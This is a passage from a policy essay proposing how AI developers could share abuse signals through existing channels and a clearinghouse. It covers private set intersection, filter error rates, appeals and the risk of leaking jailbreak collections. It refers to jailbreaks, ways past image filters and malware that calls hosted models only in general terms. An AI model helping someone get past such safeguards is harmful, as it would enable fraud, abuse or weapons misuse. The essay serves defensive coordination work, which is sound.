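The larger problem is that AI developers have no shared channel for information about ordinary fraud. They could join fraud databases that banks already use, such as Cifas in Britain, so they wouldn't have to judge suspicious letters alone.

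#### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks come closer to meeting the conditions. Attackers reuse servers and malicious files, security companies already have ways to share data about both, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects much of this sharing while it remains in force.

The traces don't last long, though. Meserole mentions malware that uses a general-purpose model to write some of its code while running, so a hash of that code may never match anything again. But malware that calls a hosted model needs an account with the provider, which can close the account and describe the unusual pattern of requests to other developers.

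Warnings also have to arrive quickly, and a committee that meets once a month would be too slow. In the first half of 2026, attackers began using 88% of newly published demonstration exploits within 48 hours, according to research by the security company CrowdStrike, cited by SiliconANGLE.

#### Biological misuse

Biological misuse meets almost none of the conditions. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, notes that demonstrable cases are rare and that government and industry have no established way to share information about them, unlike in cybersecurity. A list would therefore contain few known examples, and listing dangerous questions and answers would itself be dangerous.

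Malicious users are also hard to recognise from a few prompts. A provider can see what the person asked, while the government may have classified information about who is trying to obtain a weapon. Because neither may understand the case alone, Hersman argues for a centre where government and industry can combine what they know.

Both sides would need to trust each other, which has become harder. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over what the company called a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic restored access 18 days later, on June 30. Hersman attributes the confusion partly to the lack of shared facts and standard procedures. For biological misuse, a small group of specialists who can discuss individual cases would be much more useful than an automated list.

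### A workable design

Because conditions differ so much across the four harms, developers should use existing channels where they work and add small ones where none exist, rather than build one large database.

| Harm | Most useful signals | Channel | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM | Hashes, addresses of abusive apps, ways past image filters | NCMEC, the IWF and Lantern | Same day |
| Fraud | Bank accounts and web addresses that a bank or the police have confirmed | Fraud databases that banks already use | Same day |
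| Cyberattacks | Servers, malware, unusual patterns of requests | Existing ISACs, or the AI-ISAC if it opens | Hours |
| Biological misuse | Ways past safeguards, a few confirmed accounts | A small group of specialists with a government contact | Hours if danger is imminent, otherwise days |

The legal limits described earlier still apply, so developers can share descriptions of methods most widely and should normally keep users' prompts to themselves.

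#### Comparing customers without exchanging lists

Suppose Provider B has removed some customers for serious abuse, and Provider A wants to know whether any of them are now its own customers. B shouldn't send A a list of names, because most of the people on it will have no connection with A. A shouldn't send B its customer list either.

Exchanging hashed email addresses does not keep the addresses private, because they are often easy to guess. Many companies use the form firstname.lastname@company.com. If developer A combines 1,000 common first names with 10,000 surnames, it gets 10 million possible addresses for one such company. An ordinary graphics card can hash them all in less than a second, and A can then see which ones match developer B's list.

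Private set intersection is a better method because it lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. The following example uses numbers small enough to check by hand. At every step, the companies keep only the remainder after dividing by 23.

1. Both providers use the same public rule to turn each email address into a number. A's two customers become 4 and 7. The two people B has removed become 4 and 9, so the person behind the number 4 is on both lists.
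2. A chooses a secret number, 3, and raises its entries to the third power. It gets 18 and 21, and sends these to B.
3. B chooses its own secret number, 5, and raises what it received to the fifth power. It gets 3 and 14, and returns them in the same order. B also raises its own entries to the fifth power and sends A the results, 12 and 8.
4. A raises 12 and 8 to the third power and gets 3 and 6. The number 3 now appears in both sets, so A knows that its first customer is on B's list.

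The method works because raising a number to the third power and then the fifth gives the same result as doing it the other way round. A doesn't learn who B's other entry is, and B learns only how many customers A checked. Real systems use enormous numbers, so that neither company can work out the other's secret.

If A is dishonest, it could still add guessed addresses to its own list to find out whom B has removed. But A has to send each guess to B, whereas it could test guesses against plain hashes on its own computers without limit. B can therefore limit the number of entries, and an independent auditor can check that they belong to real customers.

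Private set intersection has other limits. A match doesn't show that the original accusation was correct, and the method misses anyone who signs up with a new email address. It also can't find an app's end users unless the app operator takes part. Privacy and antitrust law still apply, so companies should only check one company's removed accounts against another's current customers, and never compare their ordinary customer lists.

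#### Thresholds and human review

Lantern's rules are a good starting point. Under them, staff confirm the abuse before sharing an account, and each recipient makes its own decision. For biological misuse, two specialists should agree before the provider shares anything about a person, because a non-specialist could easily mistake ordinary research for a threat.

A lower threshold for sharing would let two providers compare people they merely suspect. If both suspect the same person, how much that strengthens the case depends on whether they tend to make mistakes for the same reasons.

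Suppose two providers have the same 10 million customers, 100 of whom are planning serious harm. Each provider's filter flags 90% of the dangerous people and 0.1% of everyone else. Each filter alone flags 90 dangerous people and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. If the two filters' errors are independent, about 81 dangerous people and ten honest ones will appear on both providers' lists, so about 89% of the people flagged twice will be dangerous.

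But a virologist's questions are likely to trigger both filters. If the second filter also flags half of the honest people whom the first one flagged, 81 dangerous people and about 5,000 honest ones would be on both lists, so only 1.6% of that group would be dangerous.

Developers should therefore measure how often their filters make the same mistakes before they treat another developer's flag as confirmation. Even then, they should compare suspicions only for the most serious harms and only when they have clear legal authority. They should use a match only to decide which cases a specialist reads first.

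#### Expiry and appeal

The expiry date for each signal should depend on its type. Account details should expire as described earlier for other shared lists, unless a company confirms new abuse. Jailbreaks can stay on file longer, but developers should retest them regularly because a new model may not be vulnerable, or an old weakness may return.

If someone appeals a decision that relied on another company's warning, the company that made the decision should ask the one that issued the warning to review its evidence again. When a provider withdraws a warning, the clearinghouse should notify every recipient within a day and ask each one to reconsider any action it took in response. Otherwise an honest researcher could win an appeal at one company and remain locked out of the other five.

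#### Small and foreign developers

A group of six large companies can't protect people who use other developers' models. It could also give its members an unfair advantage if customers see membership as proof of safety. Small developers should be able to join if they can keep information confidential and have someone who can act on a warning. Fees should depend on revenue, and an independent board should decide who joins, so that incumbents can't keep out rivals.

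Sharing with foreign developers is harder. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of copying its models, and would understandably hesitate to send them working jailbreaks. Export controls may also restrict what American companies can share, which is why Meserole asked for clearer guidance. But a Chinese developer can act on the address of a fraudulent website without learning anything sensitive about Claude. Different levels of access would let foreign companies receive such warnings without seeing every member's weaknesses.

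#### What to publish

The clearinghouse should publish how many signals of each type it handled, how many companies contributed, how long delivery took, how many warnings were wrong and how many people appealed successfully. For account signals, it could use the random-sample test proposed earlier for Lantern.

Sharing jailbreaks quickly matters more than sharing many of them. Suppose a jailbreak works on four companies' models, and the three that didn't discover it would each have taken 20 days to find and fix the problem. If a warning lets them fix it in three days, sharing prevents a total of 51 days of exposure across the three companies. A total like this would be a rough estimate, but outsiders would learn much more from it than from a description of sharing as "promising".

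### Objections

#### Free riding

Investigating abuse is expensive, and a company that receives other companies' warnings may employ fewer investigators. About half of Lantern's participants shared no signals in 2025, which suggests that this risk is real, although some of them had recently joined.

Requiring every company to contribute a certain number of signals would make things worse, because companies could meet the quota with trivial warnings. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that badly defined arrangements can overwhelm participants with low-value information. It would be better to publish which large members contribute and require each of them to keep a competent investigation team. Free riding by a startup matters much less, because sending a warning to one more company takes almost no extra work and may protect that company's users.

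#### Leaks

A collection of working jailbreaks would be extremely useful to an attacker, and the risk of a leak grows with the number of members in the sharing group. If each member has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 6% with six members and 33% with 40.

This is a strong argument against sharing everything with every member. The clearinghouse could instead test a new jailbreak against each member's model and send the full text only to companies whose models fail. The others would need to know only that their models passed. Information that companies give to the government can also leak or become public under disclosure laws, so Meserole wants clear rules about when that could happen.

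#### Commercial motives

Companies might use safety warnings to weaken competitors. For example, a startup that tests AI models may send thousands of similar questions to several developers' models and save the answers, which is legitimate but looks a lot like trying to copy the models. If developers put suspected copiers on the same list as people who plan cyberattacks, the startup could lose access to every model it needs.

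Developers should therefore share warnings about copying through a separate channel, and never treat suspected copying as evidence of other abuse. Independent governance would also help, and SAFE's proposed rule against control by a single vendor is a good starting point. A security executive quoted by SiliconANGLE compared developers that warn of AI attacks while releasing more capable models to "an arsonist selling fire extinguishers". The comparison is too harsh to apply to every warning, but it is a good reason to let outsiders check the evidence.

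#### Open-weight models

Someone banned by every hosted provider can still switch to an open-weight model, so sharing account details does little to prevent fake nudes, which open-weight models already produce well. Sharing helps more against attacks that require the greater abilities of hosted models, but this benefit shrinks as open-weight models catch up.

This objection is decisive against the idea that developers could stop most misuse by sharing lists of banned customers. It is weaker against sharing methods and technical traces, because that information can also help companies that don't run models. For example, a bank that blocks a fraudulent account stops the payment regardless of which model wrote the invoice.
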